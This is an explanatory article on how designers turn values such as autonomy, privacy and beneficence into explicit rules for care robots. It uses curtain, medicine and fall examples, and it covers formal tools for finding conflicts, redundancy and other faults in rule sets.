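# Value Trade-offs in Ethical Rule Sets for Robots, and How to Compare Candidate Rules

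## What ethical rules for a robot look like

Engineers who build robots for homes, hospitals and care centres can write explicit rules for how the robot should treat the people around it. These rules limit how the robot does its task rather than defining the task, for instance by requiring it to ask before it touches someone. Almost every such rule protects one value but compromises another to some degree, and a design team will usually have several versions of a rule to choose from. Comparing them takes moral philosophy, software engineering and, when people disagree about the answer, some voting theory.

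*From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot whose main job is to help a user dress at home. It has moving arms that handle clothing, cameras that follow the user's limbs, speech recognition, a synthetic voice, and a connection to a remote support team. It also controls the lights and curtains, and monitors the user's well-being with software that looks for distress in the voice and face. One of its rules is that when the user tells it to open the curtains, it opens them. Even this simple rule can compromise the user's privacy, because the user may be half dressed in front of the window when the curtains open.

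### Principle, proxy, rule, defeater, rule set

A principle, or value, is a general consideration that counts for or against an action. The principle behind the curtain rule is autonomy, since users decide about the curtains in their own homes. No sensor detects autonomy, so a designer needs a proxy, something observable that stands in for the principle. Townsend and colleagues use two proxies for autonomy: the user's consent to the robot's next action, and the user's instructions. The robot can recognise a spoken instruction, so a designer can write a rule about it. A rule has the form "when this happens, do that", and both halves must name something the robot can sense or do.

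A proxy can be satisfied even when the principle it stands for is not. Someone may agree to wear a scratchy jumper because agreeing is less tiring than arguing, and the robot would still record consent. Townsend and colleagues accept the general point, writing that a set of rules about privacy need not capture everything that respect for privacy involves.

A defeater is an "unless" clause that cancels or replaces what a rule requires in stated circumstances, as in "unless the user is undressed". Some papers call it a hedge clause. Such clauses predate both terms. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, listed first in Robohub's *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019), require a robot to obey human orders unless an order conflicts with the law against harming people.

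A rule set is all the rules that one version of the robot would follow. Townsend and colleagues also write rules that require the dressing robot to close the curtains before dressing the user (unless the room is on the third floor or higher), to tell the user when software is reading their emotions, and to collect no more personal information than it needs. They call their rules SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they derive them from.

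### Seven values, with a robot for each

Autonomy is a person's capacity to make their own decisions about what matters in their life. (An "autonomous" robot is one that acts without a person steering it.) In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) give the example of a home-care robot for people with mild cognitive and physical impairments. If the robot detects the user lying on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes. If the user does not assent to the call, the robot must not call during those four minutes.

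Privacy here means both control over personal information and freedom from intrusion on one's body and personal space. The dressing robot's designers gave it a voice-only line to the support team to protect bodily privacy, because the user may be undressed when the robot needs help. But the robot may use video when a distressed user is fully dressed.

Explainability and transparency are closely related, and Townsend and colleagues list them as a single concern in one place and separately in another. It helps to distinguish them. A robot is explainable if it can give the reason for a particular action, such as refusing to open the curtains. It is transparent if people can know how it works and what it infers about them, whether or not anything has gone wrong. For example, telling the user that emotion-recognition software is running makes the robot more transparent.

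Fairness means giving nobody an unjustified advantage or disadvantage, which sometimes requires treating people differently. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2023) describes an automaton that calls people to the desk of a public office in order of arrival. Ana holds number 3 and has agreed in advance to give way to blind visitors. Luc, who is blind, holds number 5 and has said he would accept such an offer. When turn 3 comes, the machine calls Luc and thanks Ana. If Luc had not asked for priority, it would have called Ana. The rule gives weight to disability only when both people agree.

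Beneficence means doing people good, and non-maleficence means not harming them, physically or psychologically. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) combines both in a single rule for a humanoid robot that coaches diabetes patients through exercises in a rehabilitation centre. When the patient stops exercising, the robot allows a minute's rest and then shows the next exercise (beneficence). If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it instead suspends the session and alerts a nurse (non-maleficence).

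### The words travel better than their meanings

Few people would leave out any of these values. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, counted the principles in 84 sets of guidelines for ethical AI. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency, which included explainability, appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, non-maleficence in 60, privacy in 47, beneficence in 41, and freedom or autonomy in 34.

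The count is now out of date, and it never measured importance. Autonomy, the value that the plain curtain rule serves, comes last of the six. The main lesson for a rule writer is that the guidelines used the same words to mean different things. Some called for transparency about source code, others about the use of data or the limits of a system. Fairness could mean the absence of bias, equal access to the technology, or a right to challenge a decision. Some documents treated autonomy as a freedom to flourish, others as freedom from manipulation or surveillance. Many left beneficence undefined, and they disagreed about who should benefit, from customers to all sentient creatures.

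The most serious problem for the curtain example is how guidelines treat privacy. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines often left it undefined and often tied it to data protection. The Asilomar principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017 and Robohub excerpts, describe personal privacy as a right to access, manage and control the data one generates. Under that definition, an open curtain is not a privacy issue. Two designers could both endorse "privacy" and write opposite rules for the dressing robot, each citing a reputable document.

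### From principles to rules in five stages

Townsend and colleagues offer a procedure for turning such words into rules. They call it a proof of concept and set aside many questions of feasibility. Its participants are the stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, builds, regulates, advises on or is affected by the robot.

1. The participants list the principles that matter for this robot in this place. Townsend and colleagues start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven basic duties (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and add principles from medical ethics, law, professional codes and local custom. They leave the list unranked, because they think that a principle's importance depends on the context.
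2. They find proxies for the principles, match the proxies to what the robot can sense and do, and write preliminary rules. The plain curtain rule comes out of this stage. Nobody can write a rule about distress for a robot that cannot detect it, although the wish for such a rule may be a reason to add the sensor.
3. They ask what each preliminary rule might damage. For the curtain rule the answer is privacy.
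4. They look for conflicts. The robot cannot both obey the instruction and keep an undressed user out of view, so the stakeholders judge which value matters more in the circumstances and write a defeater.
5. They label the rule by the kind of norm behind it, mark which values it helps or harms, and examine the amended rule for new trouble. Here they find some. A user whom the robot refuses may become highly distressed, which is a psychological harm, so they add a second defeater.

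Each amended rule goes back to stage 3. The loop ends when another round would add nothing to the participants' confidence. Townsend and colleagues do not claim that the list of exceptions is then complete, and they doubt it ever could be. They mention one more exception in the curtain example, which is that the robot could open the curtains at night with the lights off without exposing anyone.

In the newer account by Calinescu and colleagues, this elicitation is one part of a longer process that also includes checking the rules, building them into the robot and verifying its behaviour. Unlike the earlier paper, their account treats stopping the project as a valid result if the participants cannot find a stable combination of rules and capabilities.

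### Four candidates for the curtains

The loop leaves several usable rules behind it, one for each point at which the participants might have stopped. Suppose four versions of the dressing robot that share every other rule and differ only in what they do when the user asks for open curtains. These are the candidates, the rule sets to compare:

1. When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, the robot opens them.
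2. As candidate 1, unless the user is undressed, in which case the robot leaves the curtains closed and explains that it cannot open them while the user is undressed.
3. As candidate 2, unless the undressed user is highly distressed, in which case the robot opens the curtains.
4. As candidate 3, except that the robot warns the undressed, highly distressed user and then opens the curtains.

The first three rules come from Townsend and colleagues. The fourth is a variant from *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*, a short conference paper by Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026). The fourth rule's last clause includes both warning the user and opening the curtains but does not specify the order, although the warning is useful only if it comes first. The paper also does not give the wording of the warning. Presumably the robot would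 tell the user that people outside may see in.

Candidates 3 and 4 contain an exception to an exception, which is hard to state precisely in ordinary English. Troquard and colleagues point out that "unless" implies less than it seems to. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she is not in Rome, but it leaves open whether she attends if she is, since she might join remotely. A rule writer therefore has to add "in which case" and spell out the alternative. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) replaces "unless" in the curtain rule with an explicit if–then–else structure.

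When several such clauses follow one another, Troquard and colleagues read them as nested: a later "unless" applies only if the earlier ones also hold. Write C0 for the request, C1 for "the user is undressed" and C2 for "the user is highly distressed", and let O0, O1 and O2 be the actions that go with them. Then the rule unfolds into three separate conditionals:

- if C0 and not C1, do O0;
- if C0 and C1 and not C2, do O1;
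- if C0 and C1 and C2, do O2.

Longer rules follow the same pattern. The formula in Casadei and colleagues imposes the same condition, although their description of it in words (the active clause is the last one whose condition holds) would on its own allow another reading. Calinescu and colleagues adopt that other reading, in which the outermost true condition decides, even if earlier conditions are false.

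The two readings part over a user who is dressed but highly distressed. If the clauses are nested, neither exception applies and the robot simply opens the curtains. If the outermost true condition decides, the distress clause applies. That changes nothing for candidate 3, where the clause also has the robot open the curtains, but under candidate 4 the robot would warn a fully clothed person about being seen, which is pointless and might well make the distress worse. So the nested reading suits the curtains better. With "calm" as shorthand for "not highly distressed", it gives these results:

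| The user asks, and is | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dressed and calm | opens | opens | opens | opens |
| dressed and highly distressed | opens | opens | opens | opens |
| undressed and calm | opens | refuses and explains | refuses and explains | refuses and explains |
| undressed and highly distressed | opens | refuses and explains | opens | warns, then opens |

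Nesting is not always harmless, because the order of the clauses can determine how soon a patient gets help. In the exercise rule of De Sanctis and colleagues, the clause about physical problems comes after two others, one for a patient who has done too few repetitions and one for a patient whom the robot has already encouraged. The robot therefore alerts the nurse only after it has tried encouragement. De Sanctis and colleagues intend this delay so that the robot can tell a lack of motivation from an injury, but they concede that severe physical problems belong in the robot's basic programming, outside the rule.

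The dressing robot that Townsend and colleagues describe could follow any of the four candidates, because it can recognise the request, observe the user, look for signs of distress, speak, and work the curtains. Each candidate also prescribes one definite response for every row of the table, so none is ambiguous. But they treat people differently. Candidate 1 may leave someone exposed to the street, and candidate 2 has a machine overrule an adult in their own home. Under candidates 3 and 4, an undressed user who stays calm has less say over the curtains than one who is very upset. Since the robot can carry out all four, we need other grounds for judging which is better.

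## Where the values conflict and how a rule can settle the conflict

A request for open curtains brings two values into conflict, and each of the four candidate rules settles it differently. Townsend and colleagues, following the philosopher John Horty, define a normative conflict as a situation in which an agent ought to do A and ought to do B but cannot do both.

*The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues, 2019) uses "tension" for any case where it appears necessary to give up one value to realise another. Some tensions are strict trade-offs, in which nobody can get more of one value without losing some of the other. Many more are contingent, meaning that they come from the present state of technology or society and a new device or arrangement might remove them. Most robot cases contain some of each, and the difference matters to a rule writer because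 a strict trade-off requires a decision about which value gives way, while a contingent tension may only require a different sensor.

### Autonomy against privacy

Whether the robot can obey without exposing anyone depends on why the user wants the curtains open. If the user wants daylight, frosted film on the window would solve the problem. Film won't help if the user wants to wave to a neighbour, because the neighbour has to see in.

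Whether the values conflict also depends on what privacy means. *Design for values* (Van de Poel, 2024) distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, using data in a health app as the example. Privacy may be secrecy, where others do not have the information; control, where people decide what to share and with whom; or "contextual integrity", where information goes only where the norms of the setting allow, as when a patient's data reach the doctor but not the employer. These conceptions apply fairly well to bodies too. If privacy is secrecy, an open window violates it whatever the user wants. But if privacy is control, an adult who knows that people on the street can see in, and still asks for this, is exercising privacy, and the robot does not protect it by refusing. The values then conflict only for users who have not noticed, or cannot understand, that they are exposed. Candidate 2 therefore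 relies on something close to the secrecy conception, and a design team that prefers this rule should say so.

### Autonomy against beneficence

Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, work through the case of a hypothetical care robot whose user refuses medicine. Respecting the refusal serves autonomy, but the user's health may suffer. The rules make the robot's response depend on whether the medicine is critical to health and on how urgent it is:

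| Medicine refused | Example | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| critical and urgent | asthma inhaler | gives the medicine and calls support within one minute |
| critical, less urgent | antibiotic | gives the medicine and calls support within two hours |
| not critical | vitamin tablet | leaves it and counts the refusal |
| not critical, tenth refusal in a row | vitamin tablet | calls support and restarts the count |

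The English and formal versions of the antibiotic rule differ slightly. The English version requires the robot to wait two hours before giving the medicine. The formal version, which the table follows, only requires the robot to act within two hours, so it could give the antibiotic a minute after the refusal. The difference matters for autonomy because those two hours are the user's chance to reconsider.

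No sensor can remove the central conflict between respecting a user's decision and protecting their health. If someone understands what insulin does and refuses it anyway, these rules have the robot protect their health. The rules include no check on whether the user understands the consequences of refusing, which is probably the first thing a nurse would want to know. Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that real cases might require an assessment of the user's emotional or cognitive state. Without one, the robot treats lucid and confused refusals alike, which is a serious gap in a rule that overrides people's decisions.

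A better sensor helps in the case of the fallen user described by Calinescu and colleagues. An unconscious person cannot assent to an emergency call, so under the original rule the robot would have treated the lack of assent as a refusal. Under the revised rule, the robot withholds the call only if the user is responsive and does not assent. It therefore now needs a way to test whether the user is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. The conflict remains when a conscious user refuses the call.

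### Privacy against safety monitoring

A camera that can detect a fall also records the user and any visitors. Redesign can do much to reduce this conflict between safety and privacy. Townsend and colleagues point out that an infrared or ultrasonic motion sensor raises fewer privacy concerns than a camera. The dressing robot's line to the support team similarly protects privacy by carrying only voice.

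Each substitution gives up some information, though. A support worker on a voice line cannot see a wound, and a simple motion sensor cannot tell whether someone is dressed. The sensor's limit affects the curtain rules, because candidates 2, 3 and 4 all need the robot to recognise an undressed user. Under these rules, the robot has to observe the user's body indoors to hide it from the street.

*Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharper case, in which a network of body sensors monitors a patient's vital signs for emergencies. The patient reduces their consent from full to partial while the system is tracking them outdoors, but switching off the sensors would compromise the system. Two requirements engineers and the system's engineer negotiated a solution. They agreed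 to anonymise the data and change how the system transmits it, and they dropped the requirement to stop outdoor tracking after a change of consent.

The sensors kept measuring after the patient withdrew permission. Anonymous data are less intrusive, but an alarm is of little use unless someone can tell which patient triggered it. Sensors with an off switch would have removed the conflict. The participants, none of whom were patients, treated the hardware as fixed and changed the rule.

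### Fairness, transparency and explanation

Checking a robot for bias can require data that privacy rules prohibit it from collecting. Suppose the dressing robot's distress detector works poorly for people with certain accents. This is a realistic worry because, as Whittlestone and colleagues note, models trained on historical data inherit the biases in those data. Under candidate 3, the robot would then open the curtains for one very upset user but not for another who was equally upset. To detect this, the developers have to compare error rates between groups, so they need to know who belongs to which group. They could avoid collecting such data from every customer by testing the detector on volunteers before selling the robot, but the volunteers would still have to disclose their background. Similarly, in the public-office queue described by Troquard and colleagues, the machine can give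 Luc priority only because he has told it that he is blind.

Transparency can weaken a safety rule by showing people how to get around it. If the robot counts only consecutive refusals of a vitamin tablet, a user who knows this can take one tablet in every ten and never trigger the call to support. An undressed user who learns how candidate 3 works will know that becoming very upset gets the curtains opened. Keeping the rules secret would prevent this, but people would then be living with a robot without knowing the rules for how it treats them. This conflict is hard to design away because users can use what they learn about the robot to influence what it does.

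The conflict between transparency and privacy is often easier to deal with. In slides hosted by KNVI, a Dutch association of information professionals, Van de Poel discusses NarxCare, which scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. One patient was refused opioids because of a high score that probably reflected medicine for her pets. A fuller explanation of the score might have exposed the mistake, but it might also have intruded on people's privacy, for instance by showing prescriptions to whoever read it. The dressing robot has a milder version of the problem when it announces within earshot of a guest that the user is undressed. It could show the message on its touch screen instead.

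Explainability and accuracy conflict when the most accurate method is too complex for anyone to explain fully. A UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy AI that substantially affects someone's life unless it can fully explain its decisions. Whittlestone and colleagues object that some algorithms diagnose illness more accurately than doctors without meeting that standard, and that users might reasonably accept them. Writing in 2019, they also cite technical work aimed at reducing this trade-off, so they do not regard it as permanent. The dressing robot's rule is easy to explain: the curtains stay closed because the user is undressed. The judgement that the user is not highly distressed is much harder to explain because it comes from a learned model of voices and faces. A detector that responded only to the words "I'm upset" would be easy to explain, but it would miss anyone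 who goes quiet when distressed.

### Putting the more salient value first

The most direct way to settle a conflict is to decide which value matters more in the situation. Townsend and colleagues call a value's importance in a situation its salience, and they base the approach on W. D. Ross's list of duties. For Ross, each duty is a real reason for or against an action, but no duty always overrides the others. Suppose a carer has promised to have someone dressed by nine, but pulling on the sleeve hurts them. Even if the pain makes it right to stop, the promise is still a reason to continue, so the carer should apologise for breaking it.

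Townsend and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, add that designers should compare the amounts of each value at stake. A designer then has to decide only whether this much exposure is worse than this much interference, not whether privacy matters more than autonomy in general. The answer can therefore differ between a window facing a blank wall and one facing a bus stop. Townsend and colleagues think people can make such judgements reasonably even without a common scale, which matters later when designers try to attach weights to values.

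Judging salience case by case avoids the crudeness of a fixed ranking. Preventing harm should not always come first because, as Townsend and colleagues note in their 2025 paper, the harm may be trivial and the interference grave. But the answer then depends on who does the judging. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect marginalised ones, and so be accepted but still morally unacceptable. The medicine case gives some grounds for this worry, because its stakeholders include patients in one passage but are doctors, nurses and carers in another.

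The 2025 paper recommends John Rawls's "veil of ignorance" as a corrective, which asks people to choose as if they did not know which position they would occupy. It cites experiments in which people behind the veil were more likely to favour the worst off. The exercise should discourage a manufacturer from choosing whatever suits manufacturers. It helps less with the curtains, because people may disagree about whether the person exposed to the street or the person overruled at home is worse off.

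### Defeaters, and why the list never ends

A defeater puts a judgement of salience into the rule, so the robot does not have to make it. The theory comes from Horty's work on defaults. A default is a rule that supports a conclusion as long as nothing stronger opposes it. Reasoning with defaults is "non-monotonic", meaning that, unlike in ordinary logic, new information can cancel a conclusion. For example, the user's request supports opening the curtains. Under candidate 3, that conclusion is cancelled if the user is undressed, but restored if the user is also highly distressed.

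New information can defeat a reason by supplying a stronger reason on the other side. For example, if the user is undressed, the robot has a stronger reason to keep the curtains closed. New information can also break the link between the reason and the conclusion. If the robot learns that "open the curtains" came from the television, it no longer has a reason to open them, even though it has no reason to keep them closed. Rule writers can easily overlook this kind of defeater because it doesn't involve a second value.

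Defeaters suit robots well because stakeholders can read them and object to them, and a machine can follow them. But they impose sharp cutoffs on gradual changes. Under candidate 3, the robot refuses to open the curtains for a moderately upset user but opens them for a slightly more upset one, even if the difference is within the detector's margin of error.

The deeper objection is that there is always another exception. The user may be undressed behind frosted glass, or may need to signal to an ambulance crew outside. Horty observed that nobody has ever produced a satisfactory rule with every exception built in, and he doubted that people could formulate, learn or reason with one. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Mike Ridge are more optimistic. They think a moral principle can be complete if it refers in general terms to all the relevant considerations that could defeat it. That may be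 a good account of moral principles, but a robot couldn't use a rule like "Open the curtains unless some relevant consideration counts against it", because the rule doesn't specify anything a camera can detect.

Townsend and colleagues side with Horty and reply that the process needs a stopping point but need not be complete. They compare the stopping point to the philosopher Richard Holton's "That's it!" clause, which closes a list of considerations so that a conclusion can follow. This seems right as far as it goes. Human carers also work with unfinished lists of exceptions, and nobody thinks they should therefore have no rules.

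But a carer who meets an unforeseen exception can think again on the spot, while a robot with fixed rules carries on. And if a team stops when another round would add nothing to the participants' confidence, the stopping point depends on who the participants are. Engineers may run out of exceptions long before someone who has been dressed by other people for years. Calinescu and colleagues still list when a set of defeaters is sufficient among the field's open problems, and call for formal stopping criteria. So the reply justifies using an incomplete rule set, but a team can't use it to judge when theirs is good enough.

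### Minimums and fixed limits

Another approach is to set a minimum for each value and accept any design that meets them all. Van de Poel calls this satisficing. It spares the team from deciding how much privacy a given amount of autonomy is worth, and it prevents any value from being traded away entirely. However, the minimums are hard to set. Suppose the minimum for privacy is that an undressed user is never exposed without a warning. Candidates 1 and 3 fail, and candidates 2 and 4 pass. Now suppose the minimum for autonomy is that a calm adult who insists can always have the curtains opened. Candidates 2 and 4 fail this test, so no candidate meets both minimums. The team must then lower a minimum or write a new rule.

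Some minimums may not be negotiable. Silva Junior and colleagues distinguish hard ethics from soft ethics, an idea they credit to the philosopher Luciano Floridi. Hard ethics consists of constraints that must stay fixed however the system adapts, such as safety and certification. Soft ethics covers values that allow interpretation and controlled trade-offs, such as autonomy, privacy and fairness.

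Autonomy does not fit entirely on the soft side, even in their own case study. They specify a goal for the patient's consent to monitoring and name autonomy as the principle behind it. They also list healthcare and data-protection regulations among the goal's sources, and classify it as legal as well as ethical and social. If the law requires consent, engineers cannot trade it away for convenience. Yet the negotiation over the body sensors came close to doing that, because consent gave way to a hardware limitation. A user's refusal of medicine could also be a hard limit, depending on local law on treating people against their will.

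Safety is not always a hard requirement either. Letting a frail person walk across the room carries some risk of a fall, and a robot that allowed no risk would keep its user in a chair all day. The distinction between hard and soft works better for particular requirements than for whole values. For example, "Do not monitor without the consent the law requires" is hard, while how often the robot should ask for consent again is soft. Most of the curtain dispute is probably about soft requirements, so the candidate rules are worth comparing.

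### Redesigning the robot or respecifying the value

Van de Poel calls a new design that avoids the conflict "innovation". For the dressing robot, an unusually simple one is available: it could offer the user a dressing gown and then open the curtains. When redesign works, it is better than any trade-off because it sacrifices little of either value. But it takes time and money, and it may not suit everyone, since some users will not want the gown. It can also create new problems. Van de Poel mentions Google Glass, camera glasses that people found intrusive even when nobody was recording.

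Respecification means keeping the design and looking for another adequate interpretation of a value. Treating privacy as control, for example, removes the curtain conflict for an informed user. But a team may choose whichever interpretation makes its problem disappear. Anonymising the body-sensor data arguably did this, by treating a patient's wish not to be measured as a wish not to be identified. One safeguard is to ask the people affected whether the new interpretation still covers what they cared about.

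### Leaving the decision to a person

The remaining option is to have a person decide when the conflict arises. Silva Junior and colleagues allow people to settle conflicts either during design or while the system is running, and want a record of each decision and the reasons for it. In the 2025 paper by Townsend and colleagues, people make the moral choice before deployment. The paper uses a "decision ladder", a diagram that runs up from noticing a situation to comparing options with goals, then down to carrying out the chosen action. Stakeholders do the comparing in advance and write the rules. The robot notices the refusal and follows those rules in responding. A person is involved during operation only as backup support. The paper leaves collecting stakeholders' views for future work, so its medicine rules are illustrations.

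A person on the spot can recognise an exception that nobody listed, which is the best available answer to the problem of endless exceptions. But somebody has to be there, two support workers may decide the same case differently, and urgent cases like the inhaler leave little time for discussion. Rakow (2025), in *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles*, argues for anticipating value conflicts during design. The argument is especially strong for vehicles because there is often no time to consult anyone.

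*Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence* (Apeiron, 2025) describes consent as a way for a person to change a norm temporarily and for a specific purpose. In the curtain case, the robot could tell an undressed user that people outside may see in, and ask whether to open the curtains anyway. If the user said yes, that would change what the robot ought to do at that window on that occasion. None of the four candidates includes this question. Under candidate 4, the robot warns the user but does not wait for an answer. Asking would not help a user who cannot understand the question, and if the robot asked every morning, users might soon say yes because they were tired of being asked.

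## Screening candidate rule sets before comparing them

Before a team compares curtain rules, it has to check that a robot could follow each candidate along with the rules that all the candidates share. A rule set's score estimates the good and harm the robot would do by obeying it. If two of the rules require opposite actions, the robot must break one, so the score can't describe what the robot would actually do. Which rule it breaks may depend on the order in which a programmer wrote them. The score is also wrong if the rules require a sensor that the robot lacks. The team also has to reject any rule set that breaks the law, however well it scores.

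When a candidate fails a check, the team usually changes a clause and checks again instead of rejecting the candidate. The change often serves one value better and another worse, so even this apparently technical stage involves ethical choices.

### The form of a rule

Software can only check rules that have an exact form. The SLEEC language provides one that stays fairly close to English. A rule has a trigger, a response and, if needed, a condition, a time limit and "unless" clauses. Triggers and responses are events, which happen at an instant and start with a capital letter. Conditions use measures, which are facts the robot can look up at any moment, and these start with a small letter. The core of candidate 3 could look like this, with time limits invented for illustration:

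```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 1 minute
unless {underDressed} then not OpenCurtain within 10 minutes
unless {highlyDistressed} then OpenCurtain within 1 minute
```

Each response specifies a single event, so the explanation to the user needs a separate rule. A writer can also add "otherwise" to give the robot a fallback if it misses a deadline.

An "unless" clause with no response of its own forbids nothing, as in ordinary English. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) uses a rule that has the robot open the curtains within 30 minutes unless the user is underdressed. The robot may still open them when the user is underdressed. A ban also needs a time limit, because without one "not OpenCurtain" covers only the instant of the request, and the robot could open the curtains a second later.

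### Four kinds of fault

A conflict exists when the robot cannot obey all its rules. Some conflicts, called vacuous in the literature, are unavoidable once a rule applies. For example, one rule might require the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, while another forbids it to open them for 40 minutes after any request. Other conflicts, called situational, arise only after a particular sequence of events.

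The version of candidate 3 above has a situational conflict with itself. Suppose an undressed, calm user asks for open curtains, gets dressed, and asks again five minutes after the first request. The second request requires the robot to open the curtains within a minute, but the ban from the first request has five minutes left. Shortening the ban to one minute would remove the conflict, but after that minute no rule would stop the robot from opening the curtains while the user was still undressed.

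A rule set has an insufficiency if the robot can obey every rule and still do something the team wanted to prevent. The team has to describe the unwanted behaviour, which the literature calls a concern, before software can check for it.

Over-restrictiveness is the opposite fault, where the rules prevent the robot from doing something it is supposed to do. Feng and colleagues give the example of a robot that must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of calling. If the team also wants the robot to stay with a fallen user for half an hour, it can't, because it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall.

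A redundant rule adds nothing to the others. When a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, one rule might have the robot signal immediately that it will open them, and another might have it open them within 20 minutes of signalling. A third rule that gives it 30 minutes from the request is then redundant. Redundancy can distort a comparison even though it doesn't change what the robot does, because a team that scores rules one by one may count the same benefit twice. It also makes later changes risky because someone may edit one rule and forget another that overlaps with it.

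The order of repairs matters because conflicts can hide other faults or look like them. For instance, if a request for open curtains always leads to a contradiction, every other rule about such requests looks redundant, because the robot can never obey all its rules after a request. Feng, Marsso and colleagues (2024), in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, recommend fixing vacuous conflicts first, then situational conflicts, then insufficiency and over-restrictiveness, and redundancy last.

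### What SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC check

The SLEEC-TK toolkit compares rules in pairs. It translates them into a formal language that represents time as a series of ticks, then searches for sequences of events in which the robot cannot obey both rules. It also finds pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other.

SLEEC-TK can also check a model of the robot against the rules. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, engineers had mistakenly let the home-care robot finish its current task before it dealt with an emergency. The user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients, and it took five minutes to call for help. This version of the robot could not meet the rule's four-minute limit, even though the rule was consistent.

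LEGOS-SLEEC examines the rule set as a whole. It translates the rules into logic and uses a solver to search for a possible course of events:

| Fault | What the solver searches for | The fault exists if the solver finds |
|---|---|---|
| vacuous conflict | events that trigger the rule and obey every rule | nothing |
| redundancy | events that break the rule and obey all the others | nothing |
| over-restrictiveness | events that include the wanted behaviour and obey every rule | nothing |
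| insufficiency | events that include the unwanted behaviour and obey every rule | an example |

Situational conflicts are harder to find because the search must look for a history after which every continuation breaks a rule. LEGOS-SLEEC detects only some of them, so a report with no situational conflicts does not prove that the rule set has none.

Checking the whole set can reveal how serious a conflict is. Suppose a robot must call support within five minutes of a fall, must unlock the front door within five minutes of calling, and must keep the door locked for ten minutes after a fall. On their own, the two door rules conflict only if the robot calls within five minutes of a fall. The calling rule requires it to do so, which means the door rules conflict after every fall.

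The curtain candidates need to be screened in the same way, because each has to work alongside the shared rules. One shared rule requires the robot to close the curtains before it dresses the user. Suppose the team tightens this rule so that the curtains must stay closed until the user is dressed. Candidate 1 now conflicts with it whenever the user asks for open curtains during dressing. Candidates 3 and 4 conflict with it if the user is also highly distressed, and candidate 2 never does. The team must decide whether the tighter rule needs exceptions before it can compare the candidates fairly, since avoiding the conflict doesn't make candidate 2 the best.

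Reasoning with SLEEC rules is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. This has not been a problem for single robots, since LEGOS-SLEEC checks a few dozen rules in less than a minute. Some faster methods work out what the robot should do at a given moment but do not check the rules for faults. In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots’ Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard handled a version of the curtain rule with a million users and ten million rooms in about 12 seconds, but their method leaves out time limits and assumes that the rules are already consistent.

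### The smoke alarm and the refused call

Calinescu and colleagues work through a more serious conflict in the home-care robot. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. But the fall rule bans the call for four minutes if a user who has fallen does not agree to it. Each rule is reasonable, but they conflict if a fire breaks out just after someone has fallen and refused help.

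Whether the robot can obey both rules depends on when the alarm sounds and how long the ban lasts. The paper gives the ban as four minutes in its table of rules but three in its text. The table below shows both lengths and the one-minute ban that the paper proposes as a repair. Times are in minutes and seconds after the fall, which is when the ban starts.

| Alarm sounds | Call due by | Four-minute ban | Three-minute ban | One-minute ban |
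|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:30 | 2:30 | cannot obey both | cannot obey both | can call after 1:00 |
| 1:30 | 3:30 | cannot obey both | can call after 3:00 | can call at once |
| 3:00 | 5:00 | can call after 4:00 | can call after 3:00 | can call at once |

A consistency check would miss some worrying cases because they contain no contradiction. If the ban lasts four minutes and the smoke alarm goes off at three minutes, the robot obeys both rules by waiting for a minute while the alarm sounds.

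One minute is the longest ban, in whole minutes, that always leaves time to respond to an alarm after a refusal. But the shorter ban gives the user less autonomy. Someone who slips, feels fine and wants to get up in their own time now has one minute in which the robot cannot call, instead of four. After that, the rule neither requires nor prevents a call. The user loses this autonomy with every refused call, although very few falls coincide with a fire.

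The repair is also incomplete. Suppose the alarm sounds, and 90 seconds later, before the robot has called, the user falls and refuses help. The robot has 30 seconds left to make the call, but the new ban applies for all 30. The robot could avoid the conflict by calling as soon as it hears the alarm, but the rules allow it to wait.

An extra defeater could lift the ban if the alarm is already sounding when the user falls, but not if the alarm starts after the refusal, because the language evaluates a rule's conditions at the moment of the trigger. Giving the smoke-alarm rule priority over the ban would cover both cases. Calinescu and colleagues mention such a priority when they describe the robot in operation, but their revised rules do not include it. With that priority, the team could have kept the four-minute ban, so the loss of autonomy may have been unnecessary.

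The fall rule is over-restrictive because it treats an unconscious user's silence as a refusal, which conflicts with the robot's purpose of getting help to an unresponsive person. Comparing rules in pairs would miss this conflict because it is between a rule and a purpose. LEGOS-SLEEC can detect it only if someone has written down the purpose with a deadline, since otherwise the robot could fulfill the purpose by calling after the ban on calling ends. The repair described earlier limits the ban to responsive users, so the team must go back and check that the robot can test whether a user responds.

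### How many faults careful people leave behind

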